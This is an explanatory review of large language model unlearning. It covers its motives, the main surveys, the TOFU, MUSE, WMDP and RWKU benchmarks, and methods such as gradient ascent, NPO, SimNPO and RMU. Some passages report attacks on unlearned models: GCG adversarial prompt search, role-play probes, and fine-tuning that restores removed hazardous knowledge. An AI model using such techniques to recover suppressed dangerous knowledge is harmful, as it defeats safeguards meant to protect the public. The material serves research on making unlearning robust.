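# Surveys of large language model unlearning from 2024 and 2025

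## What language model unlearning is, and which surveys review it

Language model unlearning means changing a trained language model, or the software around it, so that it no longer retains or outputs chosen content. A large language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and its knowledge is spread across billions of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted. Developers can't simply look up a fact in the weights and delete it, so to stop the model from reciting a novel or giving out someone's phone number, they have to adjust the weights until its behaviour changes or block the content in its input or output.

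Much of the motive for unlearning is legal. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a label for review papers in computer security), cite Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people demand that their personal data be erased, and the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Developers also worry about misuse, since a model that really no longer has dangerous knowledge can't reveal it, even if a user gets around its refusals.

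Before large language models, researchers studied machine unlearning mainly in classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why the older methods work poorly on language models: retraining models this large costs too much, language models write open-ended answers rather than picking labels, and companies often sell access to a model without exposing its weights.

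### The forget set, the retain set and the objective

An unlearning job usually starts from two collections of text. The forget set holds examples that stand for what the model should lose. The retain set holds examples of what it should keep, and its purpose is to limit the damage. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the common objective like this:

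$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_f)\in D_f}\big[\ell(y_f \mid x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\big[\ell(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the forget loss, and the right-hand term, without its multiplier, is the retain loss. Training adjusts the model's weights, $\theta$, to minimize the sum. $D_f$ is the forget set, $D_r$ is the retain set, and $x$ is an input from either set, such as a question. $y$ is the response that the model should keep giving to a retain-set input, while $y_f$ is the response that the developer wants to a forget-set input after unlearning, such as "I don't know" or a harmless substitute. The function $\ell$ is the prediction loss, which grows as the model assigns a response a lower probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the set. The multiplier $\lambda$, which is zero or more, sets how much the retain loss counts.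 If $\lambda$ is zero, as it is in effect for a developer without a retain set, the objective has no term for preserving the model's other responses.

*A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2025) puts a minus sign in front of the forget loss in its objective. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' formulation because the two losses measure different errors. Li, Geng and colleagues measure the model's error on the original answers, which it should lose, so they want that error to rise. Liu and colleagues want the error to fall because they measure it on the replacement answer. Gradient ascent, the simplest of the main methods, raises the error on the original answers and specifies no replacement.

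In the textbook definition, the retain set is all of the training data minus the forget set. Few developers can use that much data, so in practice it is a small sample. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), whose paper *RWKU* introduces one of the benchmarks below, warn that a sample unlike the rest of the training data can hurt the model. The forget set need not come from the training data. A developer can assemble one from text extracted from the model or synthesize one from a description of the concept. The method then has to generalize from these examples to the broader knowledge they represent.

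Inference-time unlearning, which changes a model's inputs or outputs but not its weights, doesn't fit the formula well. Ren and colleagues use a broader definition that covers it. They define unlearning as finding, among all the output distributions a method can reach, the one closest to the output of an ideally unlearned model.

### Retraining as the ideal

The ideal way to unlearn data is to retrain the model from scratch on everything except the forget set, which is the data to be removed. Researchers call this exact unlearning. It settles what forgetting means, because a model can't retain text it was never trained on. Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to make it similar to the one that retraining would have produced.

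Retraining is too expensive for most purposes, and deletion requests arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart. If the law allows 30 days to comply, one retraining run can't satisfy both requests in time. Outsiders also usually can't get the training data, and even the developer may be unable to find every document from which the model learned a given fact.

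SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training makes retraining take less computation. The developer divides the data into parts and saves copies of the model during training. To delete text, the developer then retrains only from a copy saved before the model was trained on that text. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) credits this approach with verifiable guarantees. But the developer has to set it up before training, so it can't be used on a model that was already trained without it.

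Using the retrained model as the yardstick changes what counts as successful unlearning. The early definition from Si and colleagues required outputs on the forget set to differ as much as possible from the original outputs, which gibberish would satisfy. A retrained model asked about a novel it wasn't trained on would instead respond as it does to any unfamiliar book. Lee and colleagues base a test on this difference. If the model assigns an abnormally low probability to a forgotten text, that reveals that the text was in the original training data, just as an abnormally high probability does.

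Comparison with a model retrained without the data suits deletion requests, where the aim is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data. It suits hazardous knowledge less well, because the developer wants to remove a capability whatever its source, and a model retrained without one batch of papers might still piece the knowledge together from others. Qiu and colleagues accept that it is usually impossible to produce the retrained model for comparison, so they use a simpler goal, that the model should no longer memorize the forget set's content and should preserve everything else.

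### Two test settings

Researchers can get around the lack of a reference model by first fine-tuning the model (training it a little further) on facts that can't have been in its earlier training data, then trying to make it unlearn some of them. They can easily make a reference model in this case by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the original model on only the facts to keep. Li, Geng and colleagues call this setting fine-tuning-then-unlearning. They contrast it with direct unlearning, which targets knowledge from pretraining, the long initial phase of training on a huge body of text. Direct unlearning normally has no reference model.

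Benchmark developers disagree about whether invented or famous people make for a more realistic test. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) use invented people in *TOFU*. They expect the right to be forgotten to matter mostly for individuals who appear in only a few documents, and they doubt that forgetting a former US president has a clear meaning. Jin and colleagues use famous people because the knowledge should already be in the model and, in real cases, may have come from many documents. The privacy argument for using famous people is weak, since few of them need this protection, but the argument from difficulty is stronger. A fact from one recent round of fine-tuning may well be easier to remove than one that appeared thousands of times in pretraining, so success with invented facts is weak evidence that a method would work on facts learned in pretraining.

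### Four benchmarks

TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. Maini and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 write them from attributes fixed in advance, such as birthplace, genre and parents' jobs. (With a looser prompt it had put most of the births in the 1970s and filled the book titles with "echoes" and "whispers".) The tester fine-tunes a model on all 4,000 pairs and then has it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 authors. Questions about the remaining invented authors, about real authors and about general world facts check for damage at increasing distance from the target. To measure forgetting, TOFU uses the truth ratio:

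$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}{P(\text{reworded right answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

Here $q$ is the question, $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and the average runs over five wrong answers in the same style as the right one. The exponent keeps long answers from being rated less likely just because of their length. A model that has learned the answer has a ratio near zero, and one that hasn't should assign right and wrong answers about the same probability. The right answer is reworded because a model can lose the exact sentence it was trained on and still favour the fact. A statistical test then compares the unlearned model's ratios with those of a model that never saw the forget set.

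MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text. Its news half consists of BBC articles published after August 2023, which Lee and colleagues split at random into forget, retain and held-out sets. The other half uses the Harry Potter series as the forget set and a fan wiki about the series as the retain set, so the model has to forget the books while keeping its knowledge about them. The paper lists the books at 3.3 million tokens in one table and 1.1 million in another. Qiu and colleagues class MUSE among the benchmarks that fine-tune the model before unlearning.

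Three of MUSE's six criteria reflect what a data owner would ask for: the model doesn't continue passages word for word, can't answer questions about them, and doesn't reveal that it trained on them. The other three matter to whoever runs the model. The model should still perform well on the retain set, and the method should handle larger forget sets and successive requests. To test whether the model reveals that it trained on the passages, MUSE uses a membership inference attack, which tries to tell training text from unseen text by how well the model predicts it. The score is the attack's success rate on the unlearned model minus its success rate on a retrained one, divided by the latter. Zero is ideal, and a large positive or negative score indicates a leak.

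*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test for direct unlearning. It has 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which experts wrote at a cost of more than $200,000. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the most dangerous material rather than the material itself, because publishing questions on that material would help attackers. Unlearning should lower accuracy towards the 25% expected from guessing, while maintaining scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Although a high WMDP score doesn't prove that a model could help an attacker, a low score suggests that it lacks the knowledge to do so.

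WMDP also supplies text for the unlearning itself. Jin and colleagues describe a forget corpus of biology papers from PubMed and documents from GitHub, with Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the retain set. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses this setup. Some sources give an older count of 4,157 questions, which comes from the Center for AI Safety's release announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.

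RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning) gives the unlearning method only the original model and a target to forget, with no text to train on, which is less than the other three benchmarks provide. The targets are 200 famous people, the most viewed on Wikipedia from a public ranking of fame. Jin and colleagues suggest having the model write about each person and using that text as a forget set. RWKU also tests more extensively than the other three benchmarks. It has 13,131 probes of the forgotten knowledge, including 6,984 adversarial ones that use role play, reversed questions and similar tricks to draw out the answer. The builders kept only questions that Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, could answer before unlearning. Another 11,379 probes cover neighbouring facts that the model should retain.

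### The surveys

Si and colleagues published a survey in November 2023, before those of 2024, when the literature was small enough that their comparison table listed only nine methods. Liu and colleagues released theirs in February 2024 and had reached a sixth version by December. Three more appeared in spring 2024: *The Frontier of Data Erasure* by Qu, Ding and colleagues, *Machine Unlearning for Traditional Models and Large Language Models* by Xu, and *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* by Blanco-Justicia and colleagues. In July, Zheyuan Liu and colleagues published a survey that also covered generative models beyond text. The three surveys from 2025 are mentioned above.

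| Date | Survey | Scope | Papers covered, where stated | Basis of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Si and colleagues | Definition, methods and test data for language models | 9 methods in a table | Training the weights, merging weights, or prompting |
| February 2024 | Liu and colleagues | Definition, methods, testing and uses | 22 studies in a table | Changes to the model or to its input |
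| March 2024 | Qu and colleagues | Short review with one test | 9 papers in a table | Structured data (classification) or unstructured data (text) |
| April 2024 | Xu | Short survey of older models and language models | – | Kind of model |
| April 2024 | Blanco-Justicia and colleagues | All routes to "digital forgetting" | – | Unlearning set apart from other routes |
| July 2024 | Zheyuan Liu and colleagues | Text and multimodal models | – | Five kinds of method, by Li, Geng and colleagues' count |
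| Early 2025 | Li, Geng and colleagues | Methods, measures and benchmarks, including multimodal ones | 10 kinds of method | Technique: fine-tuning, local changes, helper models, input and output |
| June 2025 | Ren and colleagues | Methods, law, testing and practical gaps | – | Intention: removal or suppression |
| October 2025 | Qiu and colleagues | Methods, 18 benchmarks and metrics | More than 180 | Stage: during training, after it, or in use |

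Much of the disagreement in the last column is harmless, since how a survey groups methods depends on what it chooses to compare. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses another grouping, sorting methods by whether they centre on data, parameters or architecture, with extra groups for hybrids and other methods.

A survey collects other people's results and usually runs no experiments, so its ratings and rankings need more care. It can establish which methods exist, how they work and what nobody has tested yet, but it is much harder to say which method works best. For example, readers can't use the table from Si and colleagues to rank unlearning by prompt against subtracting weights, because the evidence for the first comes from text classification with models of at most 1.1 billion parameters, while the evidence for the second comes from GPT-2 and from CLIP, an image model.

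Shared benchmarks have helped, but only to a limited extent. Qiu and colleagues list 31 papers that used TOFU, 17 that used WMDP, 10 that used MUSE and 3 that used RWKU. Only two papers are listed under all three of TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, and no paper is listed under all four benchmarks.

Agreement between surveys is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they cover the same papers. Six of the nine methods in the 2023 table are also among the nine that Qu and colleagues compare. For the same study of gradient ascent, one table lists the test models as GPT-Neo and OPT, while the other lists BERT and RoBERTa. Only Qu and colleagues ran a test of their own, and it covered a single model, a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had already trained to forget Harry Potter.

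## Gradient ascent and preference-style methods

A language model learns by gradient descent on its prediction loss. For a text $x$, this loss is the sum of the negative log-probabilities that the model gave to each token:

$$\ell(x;\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is all the text before it, and $T$ is the length of the text. The gradient, $\nabla\ell$, is the direction in which a change to the weights raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training takes a small step the opposite way, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla\ell$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and applies the step to the forget set:

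$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla\ell(x;\theta)$$

When the forget set consists of questions $x$ with answers $y$, gradient ascent minimizes the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Ascent steps on the loss for a text are meant to roughly undo the descent steps by which the model learned that text.

### The first experiment on language models

Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, were to their knowledge the first to make a language model forget specific passages. They used the open model GPT-Neo in versions with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters. The forget set was 32 passages of 200 tokens each, drawn from 15,000 passages of GPT-Neo's training data that were known to be fairly easy to extract.

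Jang and colleagues measured forgetting in two ways. For extraction likelihood, they gave the model the start of a passage, at many different lengths, and counted how many ten-token runs of its continuation matched the real one. Memorization accuracy is how often the model's top guess for the next token is right. They stopped training once both scores fell below the model's average on text it had never seen.

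For the largest model, extraction likelihood fell from 70.4% to 1.6% and memorization accuracy from 93.4% to 31.0%. Average accuracy on nine language tasks fell only slightly, from 52.3% to 51.9%. Unlearning took an estimated 3.5 million times less computation than retraining. The smallest model fared much worse, with its task accuracy falling from 43.4% to 39.9% and its score on dialogue tasks from 9.4 to 2.6.

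The amount and kind of text being unlearned also affected task accuracy. When Jang and colleagues made a model forget 128 passages at once, accuracy dropped substantially at every model size, but it hardly dropped when they split the same passages into four batches of 32 and unlearned them in turn. Forgetting eight passages of company email lowered the 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 0.4 points, while forgetting eight passages from patents lowered it by 4.5.

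Later reviews sometimes omit these conditions. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes the performance loss from knowledge unlearning as minimal or negligible. That is true of unlearning 32 passages from the 2.7-billion-parameter model, but not of the smallest model or of unlearning 128 passages at once.

### Why gradient ascent ends in collapse

Jang and colleagues needed a stopping rule because the gradient-ascent loss has no lowest value. An ordinary training loss can't go below zero, which it reaches when the model gives every right token a probability of 1. The gradient-ascent loss is −4.6 when that probability is 1% and −13.8 when it is one in a million, and it keeps falling as the probability approaches zero.

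Gradient ascent also pushes harder as the model forgets, which makes matters worse. A model computes a raw score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. If the right token has probability $p$, ordinary training raises its score with a force proportional to $1-p$, which shrinks as the model learns, so training settles down. Gradient ascent lowers the score with the same force, which is near zero for a passage the model has memorized and near its maximum once the passage has become improbable. The force then stays there for as long as training continues. Because the same weights produce the rest of the model's output, that output eventually breaks down too. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this catastrophic collapse.

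*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) describes using gradient ascent to stop OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta, from giving harmful answers. After about 200 batches, the model still gave harmful replies, even though its loss on the forget set had passed 60, which would suggest thorough forgetting. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful questions with blank space or scraps of nonsense, but it also failed on ordinary questions. Asked which language people in Europe speak, it printed "### Answer:" over and over. A developer who watches only the loss would therefore stop too early, but waiting for the behaviour to change may leave the model unusable.

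### Repairs that use the retain set

The simplest repair is to keep training the model on the retain set while it unlearns the forget set. Researchers call the combination gradient difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Minimizing this lowers the probability of forget-set answers and raises that of retain-set answers. The other common repair replaces the retain loss with a penalty based on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

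$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\Big[\sum_{v} p_0(v)\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}\Big]$$

The sum runs over every possible next token $v$, and $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the original and current models assign to it. The penalty is zero when these probabilities match exactly. The retain loss only raises the probability of the token that came next in the retain set, whereas the KL penalty also preserves how the original model ranked all the others, but the developer has to run the original model alongside the new one.

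Yao and colleagues found that the KL penalty preserved normal behaviour better than a plain retain loss, and that the retain data should have the same format as the forget data. Otherwise the model can learn a shortcut, such as failing on anything phrased as a question. They also added a term that trains the model to answer forget-set questions with random, unrelated but grammatical text. On Llama 2 7B, the share of harmful replies to harmful questions outside the forget set fell from 51.5% to 1% without the random-answer term and to 3% with it. They also fine-tuned the same model on the first Harry Potter book and then had it unlearn the book. The share of prompts that drew out the book's text fell from 81% to 0% or 1%.

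The rows that Yao and colleagues label "GA" include the KL penalty, so they aren't results for gradient ascent alone. After unlearning Harry Potter, the models mostly answered prompts from the book by repeating a single character. Yao and colleagues openly accept this, since their aim was to stop bad output with little computation. Their method used about 2% of the computing time of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train a chatbot on people's judgements. Accepting such output also makes their reduction in hallucinated answers, from 49.5% to 13%, less impressive than it sounds, because a string of repeated characters can't be false.

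### The TOFU baselines

Maini and colleagues applied the stricter standard of comparison with a retrained model in TOFU, which reports two measures. Forget quality is the p-value of the truth-ratio test. By convention, a value below 0.05 means that the test distinguishes the unlearned model from a retrained one. Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores on material the model should keep, so a single score near zero pulls it down almost to zero.

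The tests covered gradient ascent, gradient difference, the KL version and training on refusals, using Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5. With only two authors to forget, the models kept their utility, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 on Llama and stayed below 0.001 on Phi. Even with twice as much training, no method exceeded 0.05 on Phi. With 10 or 20 authors to forget, some models reached high forget quality but were by then unusable. A few produced gibberish after two passes through the forget set, even when training also used the retain set. One began a sensible sentence about an author's successful series and ended it with "running running running".

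Maini and colleagues point out that high forget quality in a broken model is partly an artefact. A model that produces gibberish assigns similarly tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can match those of a model that never learned the facts. Forget quality therefore means little unless utility is also reported.

With the retain set, gradient difference outperformed gradient ascent, but it did more damage to topics closer to the target. When Llama forgot 10 authors, its answers about the other invented authors got much worse, those about real authors got somewhat worse, and those about world facts hardly changed. The retain term can only counteract the forget term, which still has no lower bound. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports the same weakness on the same two models. Gradient difference lost a lot of utility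 there, and replacing its gradient-ascent term with a different loss largely prevented this.

The baselines became the usual comparison for new methods, and *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the field's "de facto testbed".

### Preferring "I don't know"

Another way to avoid a loss that can fall to minus infinity is to train the model to give a different response. Maini and colleagues paired each forget-set question with one of 100 refusals, such as "I'm not sure", and minimized the ordinary loss on these pairs plus the retain loss. They call this preference optimization, although it is ordinary supervised training that never compares the refusal with the true answer.

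Direct preference optimization (DPO) does teach that comparison. Developers normally use it to train chatbots on pairs of answers that people have ranked. For unlearning, the preferred answer $y_w$ is "I don't know" and the dispreferred answer $y_l$ is the true one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

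The function $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the refusal becomes more likely, and the true answer less likely, than under the original model. The parameter $\beta$ controls how quickly the gradient weakens as these changes grow.

Maini and colleagues found DPO unstable on TOFU and left it out of their results. Zhang and colleagues got it to run, but both DPO and supervised refusal training made the model answer "I don't know" to commonsense questions as well. Refusals are also a poor match for the retraining ideal, because a model that had never read about an invented author would probably guess. Teaching a model to refuse also doesn't necessarily change which answer it assigns a higher probability, which is what the truth ratio measures.

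### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues simply deleted the preferred answer from the DPO loss. What remains, apart from a factor of two, is negative preference optimization (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

As the answer's probability approaches zero, the bracket approaches $\log 1$, so the loss is bounded below by zero. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the loss would have no lower bound and would equal the gradient ascent loss plus a constant.

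The gradient shows how NPO brakes. Write $r$ for the ratio of the answer's current to its original probability, raised to the power $\beta$. Then

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\frac{2r}{1+r}\;\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

This is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight. At the start of unlearning, the two models are identical, so $r=1$ and the weight is 1. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the answer's log-probability has fallen by 50, then $r = e^{-0.1\times 50} = e^{-5} \approx 0.0067$, and the weight is about 0.013.

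| Fall in the answer's log-probability | $r$ (with $\beta = 0.1$) | Weight in NPO | Weight in gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 1 |

At that point NPO gives the example almost no weight, while gradient ascent still gives it full weight. Spread evenly over an answer of 50 tokens, the fall would take a token's probability from 0.99 to about 0.36, which could still leave it as the model's first choice. A larger $\beta$ makes NPO's weight shrink sooner, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

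Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about this braking for logistic regression, a simple model that sorts inputs into two classes. The theorem assumes that there are no more forget examples than input dimensions and that the examples barely overlap. Under gradient ascent, the model's raw scores on the forget set move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps, $t$. Under NPO, they move roughly in proportion to $\log t$, which is exponentially slower.

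The theorem is therefore about the speed of drift, and it covers a far simpler model than a language model. NPO still drifts without limit, though slowly. The proof also doesn't establish that knowledge has left the weights, because it tracks how far the scores have moved and not what someone could still recover. Ren and colleagues based their survey on this issue. Slower movement may even mean weaker forgetting. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compares the gradients of the two losses on TOFU and concludes that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO.

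The improvement on TOFU was large. Zhang and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama-2-7B, with ten passes through the forget set and five random seeds. When forgetting 10 authors, only versions of NPO got forget quality above 0.05. When forgetting 20, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that did so while keeping most of the model's utility. Its answers about forgotten authors were typically fluent and wrong, much as a retrained model's would be. With heavier weights on the retain loss, it also passed 0.05 when forgetting 50% and 90% of the authors, though for these larger sets they computed forget quality only on questions from the standard 10% set.

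The retain loss improved forgetting as well as utility. Forget quality rose as the researchers increased the loss's weight from 0 to 2, but had dropped by the time the weight reached 5. They guess that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO targets the facts in it.

These scores call for caution for two reasons. First, Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch (pass through the forget set) where its forget quality peaked. This also helps gradient ascent, which peaked at the sixth training step and then declined sharply when there were two authors to forget. But developers need a retrained model for comparison to find the peak, and they don't normally have one. NPO depends less on the choice of epoch because its forget quality levels off and stays there. Second, a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test failed to find a difference, which is more likely when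 the forget set has just 40 questions.

### SimNPO

NPO judges progress by how far an answer has fallen from its original probability. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that this is the wrong yardstick. An answer that the original model barely knew needs little unlearning and one it knew by heart needs a lot, yet NPO tries to push both down by a similar ratio. Also, because the weight is 1 for every example at the start, NPO begins as gradient ascent and does some of the same early damage. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the loss and divides by the length of the answer, $|y|$:

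$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

The margin $\gamma$ demands a further drop in probability, and Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero. The weight on the gradient becomes

$$\frac{2s}{1+s}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}, \qquad s = p_\theta(y\mid x)^{\beta/|y|}$$

The weight now depends on the answer's current probability, averaged over its tokens. For an answer with a probability near 1, the weight is about 0.1 if the answer has 10 tokens and 0.02 if it has 50, so long answers no longer dominate.

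Fan and colleagues compared the methods on forgetting 10 TOFU authors with the chat version of Llama-2-7B, averaging over five trials:

| Method | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Retrained model | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 0.000000004 | 0.56 |
| Refusal training | 0.000000002 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 |
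| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 |

The gap between NPO and the older methods is very large. The gap between NPO and SimNPO is much harder to interpret, because NPO's 0.79 and SimNPO's 0.99 both mean that the test found no difference from retraining. Fan and colleagues' evidence that NPO works less well on short answers is hard to interpret for the same reason, since NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter half of the forget set and 0.81 on the longer half. Their result for strongly memorized answers is more convincing, because NPO's forget quality fell almost to zero on those answers.

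For the authors that the model was supposed to remember, the overlap between its answers and the correct ones fell from 0.98 to 0.47 with NPO and 0.54 with SimNPO. The utility column barely reflects this damage because it is a harmonic mean, and several of its other components were already low in the original model.

The real news articles in MUSE were harder for both methods. The original model scored 62.9 on questions about the articles to forget, and a model retrained without them scored 33.3. NPO lowered the score only to 56.9 and SimNPO to 44.8, while on the articles to keep, both fell from 54.3 to below 40. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, SimNPO removed too much. It scored zero on questions about the books, while a model never trained on them scored 28.9. But it kept much more of the related knowledge than NPO, scoring 48.3 against 23.7 (the original model scored 67.0).

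Fan and colleagues then tested relearning by fine-tuning the unlearned models on a fifth of the TOFU forget set. Forget quality declined more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO.

In August 2026, *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) still included SimNPO among the methods it tested. That paper describes SimNPO as having no explicit retain objective, whereas Fan and colleagues combine the loss with training on the retain set. Results labeled "SimNPO" can therefore come from different objectives, as with the "GA" rows in Yao and colleagues' tables.

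## Representation misdirection and inference-time methods

Gradient ascent and related methods train on the probabilities that a model assigns to an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced with the WMDP benchmark, trains on the model's activations instead. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in a text and passes to the next layer. RMU trains the model to scramble these lists partway through the network when the text is about the target topic, so the later layers receive little usable information.

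### How RMU works

1. Choose a layer, $\ell$, usually an early one. Li and colleagues used layer 7 in Zephyr-7B and layer 15 in the larger Yi-34B.
2. Draw one random vector $u$ of length 1, with as many entries as the layer's activations, and keep it for the whole run.
3. Multiply it by a constant $c$, which sets how large the activations should become.
4. Train the model so that its activations on forget-set text move toward $cu$, while those on retain-set text stay where they were.
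5. Update only the weights in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$.

The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big[\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2\big]$$

Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ of the model being trained, $h_0(x)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the length of a vector. The forget term on the left measures how far forget-set activations are from the random target. The retain term measures how far retain-set activations have moved from their original values, and $\alpha$ is its weight (1,200 for Zephyr and 350 for Yi). Neither term can fall below zero, so the RMU loss has a lower limit, whereas gradient ascent can raise the forget-set loss without limit.

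Li and colleagues' first version of RMU, called CUT, compared the model's activations on "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those on the same sentence about an expert, and pushed the activations along the difference. Further tests showed that the forgetting came from making the activations larger, not from the direction, so they switched to a random vector. The original idea of giving the model a novice's knowledge therefore doesn't describe what RMU does.

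The direction can still affect other behaviour. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random vector with one that represents truthfulness. This raised the scores of Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, and the models still unlearned the WMDP material.

### The WMDP results

Li and colleagues applied RMU to biology and cybersecurity but not to chemistry, where they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. The table gives scores before and after unlearning, in percent except for MT-Bench. Random guessing would score 25% on WMDP.

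| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

None of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr performed nearly as well as RMU. SCRUB, the best of them on biology, reduced accuracy to 43.8% but also lowered MMLU to 51.2%. RMU's forgetting extended to 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these questions before and after unlearning was similar to accuracy on WMDP itself.

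MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, so the average hides most of the damage to topics close to the unlearned material. After unlearning, Zephyr's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9% on MMLU's virology questions, which is about chance level, and from 65% to 45% on computer security. Its college biology score fell by only about five points. In a separate test, Li and colleagues made Zephyr unlearn law. Accuracy on the two law subjects fell from 56.7% to 27.8%, and accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, also fell, from 71.3% to 37.0%.

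The choice of retain set probably explains some of this. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology and computing texts to use as retain sets, but found that RMU worked better with Wikitext, because text similar to the forget set retaught the model the forgotten material. Wikitext contains only general encyclopedia articles, so the loss does not specifically penalize the model for forgetting introductory virology.

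Li and colleagues also attacked the unlearned Yi-34B with GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that makes a model answer a question it would normally refuse. GCG got the original model to answer within 50 search steps, while the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They tested only one biology question and one cybersecurity question.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, explain how RMU could resist GCG even if the knowledge remains in the model. GCG chooses its tokens by following a gradient, which indicates how each change to the prompt would affect the answer. If RMU sends every forget-set text to nearly the same point, changing the prompt hardly changes the activations, so the gradient is close to zero and can't guide the search. RMU failed against fine-tuning, which changes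 the weights instead of the prompt. When Li and colleagues trained an unlearned Mistral-7B on the cybersecurity forget set, its WMDP performance recovered. They say that RMU doesn't protect a model whose weights are public.

### Adaptive and selective versions

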